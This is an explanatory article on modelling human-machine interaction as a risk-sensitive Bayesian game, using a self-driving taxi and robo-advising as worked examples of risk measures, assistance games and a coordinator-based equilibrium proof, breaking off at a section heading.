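# Human-AI interaction modelled as a game when human and machine weigh risks differently

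## What does it mean for a person and a machine to weigh risk differently?

People and machines increasingly share tasks whose results neither can predict exactly, such as driving through traffic, managing investments or planning a course of medical treatment. Researchers in economics, control engineering and artificial intelligence model these tasks as games, in the mathematical sense of situations where each party's best choice depends on what the other does. The person and the machine may both want the task to go well for the person and still disagree, because one tolerates more uncertainty than the other.

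Suppose a self-driving taxi can reach the station by two roads. The fast road takes 20 minutes on nine days out of ten and 70 minutes on the tenth, when it jams. The back road takes 30 minutes every day. The fast road averages 25 minutes, so a passenger who makes the trip daily saves time over the year by using it. A passenger with a train to catch may still want the back road, but a taxi that minimises average journey time will take the fast one. The passenger and the taxi both favour short journeys and agree on the facts about the traffic, but they differ in risk attitude, which is how much an agent dislikes or seeks uncertainty in outcomes, beyond their average value. These figures are invented, but *Risk-Sensitive Cooperative Games for Human-Machine Systems* (Capponi, Ghanadan and Stern, 2017) uses a similar taxi to introduce a model that later sections return to often.

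### Risk attitudes and how to score them

A risk-neutral passenger compares the roads only by average travel time and takes the fast one. A risk-averse passenger accepts a longer average time in exchange for less uncertainty. A risk-seeking passenger accepts a longer average time in exchange for more uncertainty, and might choose the fast road even over one that always took 24 minutes.

Engineers have mostly used one of two extremes, planning for the average cost or for the worst case. In *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, Majumdar and Pavone (2017) ask whether a passenger would be content to hear that her car does not crash on average. They find planning for the worst case no better as a general rule, since a car whose only goal is never to crash would never leave the garage. Engineers can choose something between these extremes by using a different risk measure, a rule that turns an uncertain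 cost into one number, where lower is better. Z denotes the uncertain cost (here the minutes spent travelling), and E[Z] denotes its average.

The mean-variance criterion, E[Z] + θ·Var[Z], adds a penalty for spread. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and θ (theta) measures how risk-averse the agent is. On the fast road the variance is 0.9 × 5² + 0.1 × 45² = 225, which gives a score of 25 + 225θ. The back road has no spread, so it scores 30 for any θ. A passenger therefore prefers the back road when θ is above roughly 0.022.

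The entropic risk measure uses an exponential in place of the square: (1/a)·log E[exp(aZ)]. A positive a expresses risk aversion, a negative a expresses risk seeking, and the score approaches the plain average as a approaches zero. Wang and Chapman (2021), in their survey *Risk-averse autonomous systems*, write the parameter with the opposite sign, so readers need to check the convention in each paper. They also point out that for mild risk attitudes the entropic score is close to the average plus a multiple of the variance, with a/2 as the multiple in the notation above. With a at 0.02, the fast road scores 27.9 minutes and the approximation gives 27.25. With a at 0.05, the score is 35.0 and the approximation gives only 30.6, because the exponential puts far more weight on the rare long delay.

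Value at risk (VaR) is a single point on the distribution. At the 20% level, it is the smallest number of minutes that the journey exceeds in no more than 20% of cases. For the fast road that number is 20, since jams happen on only 10% of days. At the 5% level it rises to 70. The 20% figure would stay the same however long the jam lasted. Majumdar and Pavone illustrate this weakness with two plans, each with three outcomes that have probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%. The corresponding losses are 1, 2 and 3 under the first plan, and 1, 1.99 and ten billion under the second. VaR at the 30% level is 2 for the first plan and 1.99 for the second, so the second plan is preferred by this measure.

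Conditional value at risk (CVaR) fixes that defect by averaging over all of the worst share of cases. The worst 20% of journeys on the fast road consist of all the jammed days and an equal number of ordinary ones, so their average is 45 minutes. Wang and Chapman give an equivalent formula, which adds to the VaR the excess above it, averaged over all journeys and divided by the share. Here it gives 20 + (0.1 × 50)/0.2 = 45. A passenger who looks at the worst half of her journeys gets 30 and is indifferent between the roads, and one who looks at all of them gets the ordinary average of 25. Under the worst-case measure, the fast road scores 70.

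| Risk measure | Setting | Score of the fast road (minutes) | Choice, with the back road at 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | risk-neutral | 25 | fast |
| Mean-variance | θ = 0.01 | 27.25 | fast |
| Mean-variance | θ = 0.05 | 36.25 | back |
| Entropic | risk-seeking, a = −0.05 | 21.9 | fast |
| Entropic | mildly averse, a = 0.02 | 27.9 | fast |
| Entropic | more averse, a = 0.05 | 35.0 | back |
| VaR | 20% level | 20 | fast |
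| VaR | 5% level | 70 | back |
| CVaR | worst 20% | 45 | back |
| Worst case | none | 70 | back |

The traffic data don't determine which row is right. Wang and Chapman think the choice must depend on the application. They give flood control as a case where variance is a poor guide, because it penalises water levels below the average as heavily as levels above it, though only high levels do damage. The same is true for a passenger who minds arriving late but not early.

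All these scores assume that the one-in-ten chance of a jam is known. Decision theorists call it ambiguity when the probabilities themselves are uncertain, and people respond to ambiguity separately from risk. Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017) recount Daniel Ellsberg's classic demonstration in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Most people prefer to draw from the first urn whether red or black wins the prize, and no single belief about the second urn can justify both choices. When a machine observes someone avoiding an unfamiliar road, the person may therefore be avoiding unknown odds as well as risk.

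### What a risk measure ought to satisfy

A risk measure is called convex if it has three properties that recur in the theory. Majumdar and Pavone explain such properties by treating the risk score as a cash deposit that an imaginary agency demands before anyone may operate a robot.

*Monotonicity* means that if one plan's cost is at least as high as another's in every circumstance, its risk score must be at least as high too. *Translation invariance* means that adding a fixed cost in every circumstance raises the score by exactly that amount. For example, if the operator adds five minutes of paperwork to every trip, the score goes up by five. *Convexity* means that a blend of two plans scores no higher than the same weighted average of their separate scores, so spreading exposure never counts as an added risk.

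Two of the most popular measures fail these conditions, mild as they sound. One is VaR, which breaks convexity. Suppose a taxi firm has two fast roads, each with the timings above, which jam on different days. If every taxi takes the same road, VaR at the 10% level is 20 minutes. If half the fleet takes each road, the average journey is 45 minutes on one day in five, and VaR at the same level rises to 45. A manager who followed VaR would therefore avoid splitting the fleet, while one who followed CVaR would split it, because CVaR at that level falls from 70 to 45. According to Majumdar and Pavone, the Basel Committee, which writes international banking standards, moved from VaR to CVaR for market risk in 2014.

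The mean-variance criterion breaks monotonicity, as in the taxi example. With θ at 0.25, the fast road scores 25 + 56.25 = 81.25, while a road that took 70 minutes every day would score 70. The criterion therefore ranks a guaranteed jam as better than a one-in-ten chance of the same jam. Majumdar and Pavone give a similar example with two robot controllers. The first costs 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability, and the second costs 2, 2, 3 or 4, so the first is never worse. But with the coefficient at 1, the first scores 3.75 and the second 3.4375, and the robot picks the second. *Monotonic mean-deviation risk measures* (Han, Wang and Wu, 2023) works out which rules of the form "average plus a penalty for spread" are monotonic. Roughly, the penalty must grow slowly enough that the score never exceeds the worst possible cost, and a penalty proportional to the variance eventually pushes the score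 past that limit.

Sources disagree on which properties the mean-variance criterion lacks. Majumdar and Pavone's summary table lists it as failing translation invariance as well as monotonicity. This is a mistake, because adding five minutes to every trip raises the average by five minutes and leaves the variance unchanged. A proof in *Avellaneda-Stoikov and Cartea-Jaimungal as One Framework* (2026), a paper on financial market making, correctly shows that translation invariance holds and monotonicity fails. The criterion is also convex. The failure of monotonicity still matters here, because Capponi and colleagues define their model for convex risk measures, use mean-variance as the running example, and then use monotonicity to prove their main theorem.

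The entropic measure has all three properties but is not proportional, meaning that doubling every cost does not double the score. Its parameter therefore needs a unit, since 0.05 per minute and 0.05 per hour are very different degrees of risk aversion. (The mean-variance θ also needs one.) The lack of proportionality also affects how the measure treats large losses. Singh and colleagues cite the result that an agent using it who is even slightly risk-averse over moderate costs becomes absurdly averse over large ones. If the jam on the fast road lasted 200 minutes instead of 70, the average would be 38 and the CVaR over the worst 20% would be 110, but the entropic score with a at 0.05 would rise from 35 to 154. CVaR has all three properties and is proportional, so it is called a coherent risk measure.

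### Three meanings of "risk"

In everyday English, "risk" means the chance of injury. The International Organization for Standardization defines it more broadly as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and Wang and Chapman adopt that sense. Research on people and machines needs finer distinctions, because a paper may use "risk" for the traffic, the passenger's temperament and the danger of a crash.

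*Context-driven risk* is uncertainty from the environment in which the task is done, such as the jam. Every score in the table above measures this kind of risk. *Human-driven risk* is the machine's uncertainty about what kind of person it serves. Capponi and colleagues, who introduced both terms, call the person's private characteristics her type. In the taxi case, her type is mainly her risk attitude, which she knows but which is hidden from the taxi.

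The machine can have its own attitude towards human-driven risk. Suppose 70% of a taxi's passengers are risk-neutral and 30% follow the mean-variance criterion with θ at 0.05. On a scale where lower is better, the fast road scores 25 for the first group and 36.25 for the second, while the back road scores 30 for everyone. A taxi that minimises the average score over passengers compares 28.4 with 30 and takes the fast road. A taxi whose maker wants no passenger badly served compares the worst scores, 36.25 and 30, and takes the back road. Both taxis use the same traffic forecast and the same estimate of who rides in them. Capponi and colleagues describe a financial version, in which an investment firm runs an automated adviser and the firm's reputation suffers if the adviser invests aggressively for a client it has misjudged. The firm's tolerance for misjudging clients is separate from each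 client's tolerance for market swings.

*Personal harm* is a loss, such as injury or ruin, that falls on the person and not on the machine. A taxi crash, for example, injures the passenger but leaves the software unchanged. Human-driven risk is a misleading name for uncertainty about the person's preferences, which is separate from danger to her. A taxi with complete information about its passenger's preferences would face no human-driven risk but could still crash with her inside. Human-driven risk can also be high when the taxi is choosing between two safe roads, if it has little information about which she would prefer. Context-driven risk and personal harm overlap, since bad weather causes crashes, but a model that assigns every loss equally to both parties cannot represent a loss that only one of them bears.

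### Games, equilibria and decisions in sequence

A game consists of players, the strategies open to each, and the cost or reward to each player for every combination of strategies. A strategy is a plan that specifies an action for every situation the player might face. A player's best response is the strategy that gives that player the best result when the other player's strategy is fixed. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to the other's, so neither can gain by changing strategy alone.

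An equilibrium can be bad for both players even when they want the same thing. Imagine that the passenger and the taxi must meet at one of two station exits and cannot communicate. The north exit is closer for both. Meeting there is an equilibrium, but so is meeting at the south exit, because whoever moved north alone would miss the other. It can help if one side commits in advance. If the taxi firm announced that its taxis always wait at the north exit, the passenger would go there too. A Stackelberg equilibrium is the outcome when a leader commits to a strategy first and the follower, having seen it, gives a best response. In *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (2021), a learning agent commits to its policy at the start of each episode and its partner then responds. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues,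 2026) notes that when both players receive the same reward, the best Nash equilibrium is also each player's Stackelberg equilibrium.

In a game with private information, each player knows its own type and has only a probability distribution over the other's. The usual assumption is a common prior, a distribution over types that everyone knows at the outset. Players revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. In a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, every type of every player gives a best response to the others' strategies under those beliefs. John Harsanyi, who formulated the theory, took players to be risk-neutral about one another's types. *Games with Incomplete Information Played by Risk-Revising Players* (Liu, 2026) instead gives each player a coherent risk measure and shows that the equilibria calculated before and after players learn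 their types can then differ. Risk-neutral players who choose a plan before learning their types will still want to follow it afterwards, but risk-averse players may not.

Journeys, investments and treatments also happen in steps. The standard model for a single decision-maker is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a cost for each action in each state, and probabilities for the next state that depend only on the present state and action. For the taxi, a state might be a junction and an action might be a turn. The solution is a policy, which assigns an action to each state, and dynamic programming finds it by working backwards from the destination.

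Planning is harder under some risk measures than others. Under the average or the entropic measure, the best turn at a junction depends only on the junction (and, on a trip of limited length, the steps left). Under CVaR or mean-variance, it can also depend on how much time the trip has already lost, so the planner has to keep track of the history. Wang and Chapman compared the entropic measure and CVaR on a simulated stormwater system. The entropic calculation took 10 minutes on 30 processor cores, and the CVaR calculation took 136 hours. They had not tuned the code for speed, so the ratio is only a rough guide, but the difference helps explain why engineers keep using the entropic measure despite its behaviour with large losses.

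In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the decision-maker does not see the state directly. It receives observations whose probabilities depend on the true state, and uses them to form a belief, a probability distribution over what the state might be. A passenger's risk attitude fits this format well, as one more part of the state that the taxi has to infer. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used the format for a game in which a robot receives the same reward as the human but does not know at first what she values. They stress that the best pair of policies in such a game is the best the two could do if they coordinated perfectly beforehand, which a robot in actual use cannot count on.

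### Why a shared goal leaves a strategic problem

A taxi and a passenger who both want the passenger's costs to be low would face an ordinary joint planning problem if her type were public and the taxi adopted her risk measure as its own. In Capponi and colleagues' model, the two equilibrium conditions coincide once the machine knows the type, and the game becomes cooperative.

When the person's type is private, her actions affect the outcome directly and also give the machine information about her. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues put the tension between these two effects at the centre of the problem. Suppose the taxi takes the back road by default and a risk-neutral passenger can override its choice, at a nuisance she values at six minutes. The fast road saves her five minutes on average, so for a single trip she should stay silent. If the taxi will remember her choice, she should speak up,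 because over two trips she saves an average of ten minutes for one six-minute nuisance. Her best action therefore depends on what the taxi will infer from it, which depends on how the taxi assumes passengers reason. If it assumes that everyone who prefers the fast road says so, it will take her silence for caution and keep her on the back road indefinitely. The assistance games of *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) include this dependence formally, since the human's optimal strategy takes the robot's current belief as one of its inputs.

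The loss from ignoring what a robot will infer from one's actions can be large. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person makes two office items, each a paperclip or a staple. A robot watches her and then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose she values a paperclip at 0.51 and a staple at 0.49. If she considered only the items she makes herself, she would make two paperclips. A robot that knew only that she preferred paperclips would then make 90 of them, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each, she gives up 0.02 on her own items, but a robot that takes this as a sign of near-indifference makes 50 of each, worth 50. The second outcome requires her to choose with the robot's inference in mind and the robot to interpret her choice accordingly.

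Differing risk attitudes can cause trouble even when there is nothing left to infer. Singh and colleagues describe a theorem that any coherent risk measure equals an ordinary average under the most pessimistic probability distribution in some set. For the fast road, CVaR over the worst 20% gives the same score, 45, as an average with the chance of a jam raised from 10% to 50%. A passenger with that attitude therefore acts as if jams came every other day, while a risk-neutral taxi acts as if they came every tenth day. More traffic data would not resolve this difference, because the two already agree on how likely jams are. Liu concludes that, in games, an equilibrium between risk-averse players who share a prior is also an equilibrium between risk-neutral players who hold different beliefs.

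Capponi and colleagues avoid this second difficulty. Their machine evaluates the journey with the passenger's own risk measure and applies its own risk attitude only to its uncertainty about her type, so revealing her type is enough to end the conflict. A taxi that applied its maker's risk measure to the traffic would keep choosing a different road from the one she prefers, even after learning her risk attitude exactly.

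## How is the interaction written down as a game?

Capponi and colleagues describe the interaction as a game that a human and a machine play over a series of steps. The state of the world and both players' actions determine the cost of each step and the probability of each possible next state. The human also has a private risk parameter, her type, which the machine never observes. The list below gives all the parts of the game, using a taxi service as an example.

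| Part | Symbol | In a taxi service |
|---|---|---|
| States | S | the taxi's position and the traffic |
| Human's actions | A_H | accepting a route or asking for another |
| Machine's actions | A_M | the routes on offer |
| Private risk parameter | θ, from a set Θ | how much the passenger dislikes an uncertain arrival time |
| Human's risk measure | ρ_θ | the mean-variance criterion with coefficient θ |
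| Machine's risk measure | ρ_M | how the firm weighs the chance of misjudging a passenger |
| Transitions | P | the chance of each next state, given the present state and both actions |
| Costs | c | minutes spent travelling |
| Prior | π | the share of passengers of each type |

An ordinary Markov decision process has states, transitions and costs. The game adds a second player, a hidden type and two risk measures. In the taxi example, the type is the passenger's mean-variance coefficient, so θ stands for both.

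### How the machine updates its belief

The machine starts from the prior and revises it after each of the human's actions. A strategy for the human, σ_H, gives the probability of each action in each situation, separately for every type. If a passenger takes action a in situation s, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

new π(θ) = π(θ)·σ_H(a | s, θ) / Σ π(θ′)·σ_H(a | s, θ′), where the sum runs over all types θ′.

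The machine multiplies its old belief in each type by the probability that this type would have taken the observed action, then rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose 90% of passengers tolerate uncertainty well and ask for the safer route on 20% of trips, while the other 10% are cautious and ask for it on 60%. When a passenger asks for the safer route, the weights are 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 for tolerant and 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 for cautious, so the probability that she is cautious rises from 10% to 0.06 / (0.18 + 0.06) = 25%.

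The traffic gives no information about the passenger's type, because the transitions depend on the state and the actions but not on her type. Only her actions are informative, and only when different types would act differently. If tolerant and cautious passengers asked for the safer route equally often, the belief would stay at 10% after any number of trips. The formula is undefined if the passenger does something that no type was expected to do, because the denominator is then zero. Game theorists have to add a further assumption about beliefs in such cases.

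### The two equilibrium conditions

Write J_θ(σ_H, σ_M) for the total cost as a passenger of type θ scores it, with her own risk measure, when she follows σ_H and the machine follows σ_M. A pair of strategies is a risk-sensitive Bayesian equilibrium if the machine updates its belief as above and two inequalities hold. The first concerns the human:

J_θ(σ_H, σ_M) ≤ J_θ(σ′_H, σ_M) for every type θ and every alternative strategy σ′_H.

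Whatever her type, the passenger cannot lower her own risk score by acting differently if the machine's strategy stays the same. She knows her type, so she has no reason to average over possible types.

The machine's strategy includes how it responds to the passenger's actions, and those responses are based on how each type of passenger normally behaves. A cautious passenger who began to act like a tolerant one would therefore get the service meant for a tolerant one. The first inequality requires that no type can gain by imitating another.

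The second inequality concerns the machine:

ρ_M[J_θ(σ_H, σ_M)] ≤ ρ_M[J_θ(σ_H, σ′_M)] for every alternative strategy σ′_M.

Here θ is the uncertain quantity, and its probabilities come from the machine's belief. The machine cannot lower its own score across the types of passenger it may be serving, as long as each type keeps to her strategy. The two conditions depend on each other, because the machine needs σ_H to interpret a passenger's actions, and her best action depends on that interpretation.

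### A risk score of a risk score

The machine's objective has one risk measure inside another, ρ_M(ρ_θ(total cost)). The passenger's risk measure, ρ_θ, covers context-driven risk, such as traffic, and produces one number for each type of passenger. The machine then uses its own measure, ρ_M, to combine those numbers into one, which accounts for human-driven risk, the uncertainty about which type is in the car.

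The order in which the two risk measures are applied matters. If the taxi applied its own measure directly to the minutes spent on the road and chose the route alone, it would treat all passengers identically, because the chance of a jam doesn't depend on who the passenger is. When the passenger's measure is applied first, the same road can score 34 for one passenger and 50 for another, so the taxi has a reason to find out which of them it is carrying.

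The outer measure compares the types' scores as certain journey times. Under the mean-variance criterion, a journey that always takes 50 minutes scores 50, so a passenger who scores an uncertain road at 50 finds it exactly as bad as a certain 50-minute trip. Comparing scores this way also assumes that a minute matters equally to every type. A surgeon on call and a tourist may have the same risk attitude but lose very different amounts from arriving late.

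The outer measure can take several forms, some of which Capponi and colleagues discuss. If ρ_M is the average, the machine minimises the mean of the passengers' scores. If ρ_M is value at risk, the machine picks a share of types to serve, say 80%, and minimises the score it can guarantee to that share, however badly the rest fare.

The second case does not quite fit the model, because the definition requires ρ_M to be convex and value at risk is not. Results that rely on convexity therefore do not automatically cover this case. Conditional value at risk would be a natural replacement.

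If the type is revealed, the belief puts all its weight on one θ, so the outer measure ρ_M is applied to a single known value, J_θ. A sensible risk measure returns a known value unchanged, so ρ_M[J_θ] = J_θ. Human and machine then minimise the same quantity, and the game becomes cooperative. This holds for any ρ_M with that property, however cautious the firm is about misjudging its passengers.

### The taxi with two routes

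A hypothetical taxi can take one of two routes. The risky route takes 30 minutes on average, with a variance of 400 (a standard deviation of 20 minutes). The safe route takes 35 minutes on average, with a variance of 100 (a standard deviation of 10 minutes). The passenger is either risk-tolerant (θ = 0.01) or cautious (θ = 0.05).

| Route | Mean | Variance | Score, tolerant passenger | Score, cautious passenger |
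|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 30 | 400 | 30 + 4 = 34 | 30 + 20 = 50 |
| Safe | 35 | 100 | 35 + 1 = 36 | 35 + 5 = 40 |

A taxi that knew the passenger's type would take the risky route for the tolerant passenger and the safe one for the cautious passenger, with scores of 34 and 40 respectively. Suppose instead that it does not know the type and the passenger cannot override its choice. Let p be the probability that she is tolerant.

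An averaging taxi compares 34p + 50(1 − p) for the risky route with 36p + 40(1 − p) for the safe one. It takes the risky route only if p is above 5/6, or about 83%. The threshold is this high because, on each passenger's own scale, the risky route is 10 minutes worse than the safe one for a cautious passenger but only 2 minutes better for a tolerant one. The tolerant type must therefore be more than five times as likely as the cautious type.

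In the belief example above, the taxi's probability that its passenger was tolerant fell from 90% to 75% after her request. That single request would move an averaging taxi from the risky route to the safe one, even though the passenger was still three times as likely to be tolerant as cautious.

Other risk measures give other thresholds.

| Taxi's rule for its uncertainty about the type | Takes the risky route when p is |
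|---|---|
| Value at risk, 20% level | at least 80% |
| Average | above 83.3% |
| Value at risk, 10% level | at least 90% |
| CVaR over the worst-served half | above 91.7% |
| CVaR over the worst-served 20% | above 96.7% |
| Worst case | 100% |

A taxi that plans for the worst case compares 50 with 40 and takes the safe route whenever both types are possible, even if only one passenger in a million is cautious. Conditional value at risk moves smoothly from the average to this extreme as the share of worst outcomes it averages over shrinks. A taxi using value at risk at the 20% level ignores cautious passengers when they make up no more than a fifth of the total, so it takes the risky route more readily than one using the plain average. A firm that chose value at risk to protect its reputation might therefore get riskier behaviour than it expected.

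This version of the example shows only how the taxi's risk measure affects its choice. The passenger has nothing to decide, so the first inequality holds trivially. She also gives the taxi no evidence about herself, so its belief stays at the prior on every trip. The interaction becomes strategic when she can override the route.

### The risk-neutral ancestor

Capponi and colleagues relate their model to cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had proposed a year earlier. Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring what a person wants from what she does. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw two flaws in using it to build helpful machines. First, a robot that watches a person make coffee and adopts her goals would try to get coffee for itself. Giving the robot the fixed aim of serving her easily fixes this. Second, the method assumes she acts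 as if nobody were watching, but making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach a robot how to make it. She would do better to explain the steps and point out where the spare supplies are.

In a CIRL game, the human and the robot act in a shared world and receive the same reward, which depends on the state, both actions and a parameter θ. The human observes θ at the start and the robot does not, though both know its prior distribution. Both aim to maximize the average total reward, with later rewards discounted. Like the later model, CIRL has a hidden type and a machine that learns, but both of its risk measures are plain averages. They don't need to be nested, because averaging over outcomes and then over types gives the overall average. The hidden type in CIRL, θ, describes what the human values, while the one in the later model describes how she feels about uncertainty.

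Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot acting alone after a period of learning should maximise the average reward under its belief about θ. When the reward is linear in θ, this means acting as if θ equalled its mean. In their office example, a paperclip is worth θ, a staple is worth 1 − θ, and every θ between 0 and 1 is equally likely at first. Suppose the human makes two staples exactly when θ is below one third. A robot that sees two staples should then act as if θ were one sixth. It therefore makes 90 staples, which have an expected value of 75, rather than 50 of each item, which have a value of 50.

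The averaging taxi fits the same pattern if the reward for a route is the negative of its mean-variance score. The two routes tie when 30 + 400θ = 35 + 100θ, so θ = 1/60, or about 0.017. The mean of θ under the taxi's belief is 0.05 − 0.04p, which falls below 1/60 exactly when p exceeds 5/6. The averaging taxi therefore chooses the best route for a passenger with the average risk aversion, and none of its real passengers may be like that.

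This translation works for a single choice of route. If the taxi can change course after a delay, the variance of the total time depends on the whole plan, and rewards for individual steps cannot in general reproduce it. CIRL also has no counterpart to the machine's own risk measure, so a CIRL robot will accept a small chance of serving someone very badly if doing so improves the average outcome. The 2017 model adds to CIRL on both points.

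CIRL established much of the strategic theory. In the best joint solution of the office example, the human makes one item of each kind whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (about 0.45 to 0.55). If she considered only her own two items, she would do so only when θ is exactly 0.5. At 51/92, she is indifferent between making two paperclips and making one item of each kind. Two paperclips plus the robot's 90 are worth 92θ = 51 to her, and one item of each kind plus the robot's 50 of each is also worth 51.

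Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also ran a simulation in which a human steered a robot around a grid and the robot then acted alone. In half of the demonstrations, the human went to the most rewarding spot and stayed there. In the other half, the human gave up some reward to visit several good areas. Across 500 randomly drawn reward functions, the robot lost less reward after the second kind of demonstration. The human was an algorithm, so the result concerns what a person would gain by teaching this way and doesn't show whether people do.

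The mathematics is more manageable than the general theory of games with private information would suggest. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that finding the best pair of strategies reduces to a partially observable Markov decision process for one imagined planner, the coordinator. Its hidden state consists of the world state and θ, so a town with 1,000 junctions and two types of passenger gives 2,000 hidden states. The robot needs to remember only the current state and its belief about θ. (Capponi and colleagues have a coordinator theorem of their own, for players with risk measures.)

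The game is hard to solve because at each step the planner must pick an action for the robot and one for every possible type of human. With three human actions and ten types, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations for the human alone. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, removed this exponential factor by using the fact that the human has full information. Their method also drops the requirement that the human be perfectly rational. It let them solve larger problems, in which the human still taught and the robot still interpreted her actions as teaching.

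Researchers now usually call these models assistance games. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study a version in which the human's preference can change every round. She sees the new preference and acts, and the assistant responds based only on her action. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* looks for robot strategies that can be computed while the robot is running. The basic form of these games does not address how a machine should weigh its own uncertainty about the person, which ρ_M was meant to capture.

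### Automated investment advice and what came after

The second application in Capponi and colleagues' paper is robo-advising, in which software manages a client's investments. The states are market conditions, the machine's actions are portfolios, and θ is the client's aversion to swings in her returns. In an interview for Columbia Engineering's *The Robot That Knows You Better Than You Do*, Capponi said that robo-advisers at the time did not adapt to their clients. He described a tool called "risk-sensitive Bayesian learning" and expected to finish designing its algorithms by the end of 2017. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, funded the work.

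*Robo-advising* (Alsabah, Capponi and colleagues, 2019) scores a portfolio by its mean return minus θ times its variance, where θ is higher for more cautious clients. It ranges from 2.2 for a client with nearly everything in stocks to 8.3 for one with about a fifth in stocks. If a client holds a share w of stocks when w* would suit her best, the score falls by θ·σ²·(w − w*)², where σ² is the variance of stock returns. Giving the most cautious client the boldest client's portfolio therefore lowers the score 8.3/2.2, or about 3.8, times as much as the reverse mistake, so the stakes are uneven, as in the taxi example.

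Alsabah and colleagues also assume that the investor's risk attitude is hidden from the adviser, but they do not model the interaction as a game. Their adviser can either choose a portfolio itself or ask the investor to choose one, which takes her time. When asked, she picks what suits her risk attitude at that moment, with random errors that cancel out on average. She does not consider what the adviser will infer from her choice, so the adviser faces a single-agent learning problem. The paper ends with a self-driving taxi service that learns from riders' choices of route. The 2017 preprint, which the paper does not cite, has the same application.

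*Personalized Robo-Advising* (Capponi, Ólafsson and Zariphopoulou, 2019) also models a client whose answers can mislead the adviser, though through bias rather than strategy. She reports less risk aversion than she really has after the market has done well, and more after it has done badly. An adviser that rarely contacts her works from stale information, but one that contacts her often gets answers coloured by her mood, so for a given degree of bias one frequency of contact is best. The paper appeared in *Management Science* in 2022 (Exaly, *List of Publications by Year*, 2024).

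The original model seems never to have been published in a journal. The computer science bibliography dblp lists Capponi and colleagues' paper only as a 2017 preprint. The paper is also missing from the curriculum vitae that Capponi was using in late 2025, although that document lists only selected publications alongside working papers. A published version might have corrected the model's inconsistency over value at risk.

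Other groups have since worked on related problems. *Risk-Sensitive Bayesian Games for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Policy Uncertainty* (2022) notes that earlier research on risk in games of this kind focused on chance events and the players' varying actions, and instead studies risk from uncertainty about the players' types, which is close to human-driven risk. Smith and Zhang (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive Theory of Mind*, design an agent that adapts to a partner whose sensitivity to risk is unknown. They describe the partner with cumulative prospect theory, a psychological model in which people overweight unlikely events and feel losses more strongly than gains, so the partner can depart from the consistent risk measures that Capponi and colleagues assume.

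## When does one planner's best solution count as an equilibrium?

An equilibrium is hard to compute directly because each party's best strategy depends on the other's. Capponi and colleagues therefore replace the two players with one imaginary planner, the coordinator, who chooses a strategy for the taxi and one for each type of passenger. They argue that the coordinator's best plan is an equilibrium of the original game. The argument is nearly right, but it fails for some of the most cautious machines. Finding the best plan is also harder than in the risk-neutral case.

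### A planner who does not know the type

The coordinator comes from control engineering, where several controllers often run one system and each sees only part of it. *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis, 2012) separates what all the controllers know from what each one knows privately. The coordinator sees only the common information, so it cannot pick the right action for a controller. Instead, it issues a prescription, a rule that assigns an action to each thing the controller might privately know. The controller applies this rule to its own information and acts.

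This can shorten the search for a good plan. In a small example, two controllers share one observation and each has a private one, and every observation and action has two possible values. Each controller has 16 strategies, so a brute-force search compares 256 pairs. A coordinator can treat the two values of the shared observation separately, with 16 pairs of prescriptions for each, so it needs only 32 comparisons. The shorter search still finds a best pair of strategies, because every pair corresponds to a coordinator's plan with the same cost, and vice versa.

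In the taxi, both parties see the traffic and all past actions, but only the passenger knows her type. The coordinator therefore prescribes a route for the taxi and, for the passenger, an action for each type she might be, such as "stay silent if tolerant, ask for the safe route if cautious". The coordinator doesn't know her type, but it knows what it prescribed for each one, so it can use Bayes' rule to work out what a request reveals about her type.

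Nayyar and colleagues prove that the coordinator faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). It can therefore replace the detailed history with its belief about everything hidden from it. Dynamic programming works backwards to find, for each belief, the prescriptions that minimise the present cost plus the expected future cost. This sum accounts for the value of the information a prescription produces, since the coordinator learns more when different types act differently.

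Capponi and colleagues use the same construction and add the belief about the passenger's type to the state. But the proof in Nayyar and colleagues covers only expected total cost, and the 2017 coordinator minimises the machine's objective, ρ_M(ρ_θ(total cost)). Plans still correspond to pairs of strategies, because that part of the argument does not depend on how costs are evaluated, but the step from full histories to beliefs does depend on it.

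### The theorem and its proof

Theorem 1 in the 2017 paper states that any solution to the coordinator's problem is a risk-sensitive Bayesian equilibrium. The proof checks the three requirements in turn.

For the solution to be an equilibrium, the machine must be unable to gain by changing its strategy alone. This holds because the coordinator minimises the machine's objective over both strategies at once, so no change to the machine's strategy alone could lower that objective further.

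The machine's beliefs must follow Bayes' rule. This holds because the coordinator updates its beliefs that way.

The passenger must also be unable to gain by changing her strategy, whatever her type. Capponi and colleagues argue this by contradiction. If one type could lower her score by departing from the strategy listed for her, the coordinator could replace only that strategy with the better one. That type's score would fall and the other types' scores would stay the same. By monotonicity, they conclude, the coordinator's objective would fall too, which is impossible if the plan was already the best.

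Leaving everything else alone takes some care, because the machine acts on a belief it calculates from the list, and a new line changes how it interprets every passenger's actions. For the comparison to work, the coordinator must be free to keep the machine's old response to each history. In the risk-neutral case, allowing this doesn't change the best achievable result, because plans based on beliefs do as well as plans based on full histories. That isn't guaranteed for other risk measures, so the coordinator has to search over plans that use the full history.

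The more serious gap is in the last step. Monotonicity guarantees only that lower costs never raise the coordinator's objective. If the objective stays the same when one type does better, there is no contradiction.

### A best plan that is not an equilibrium

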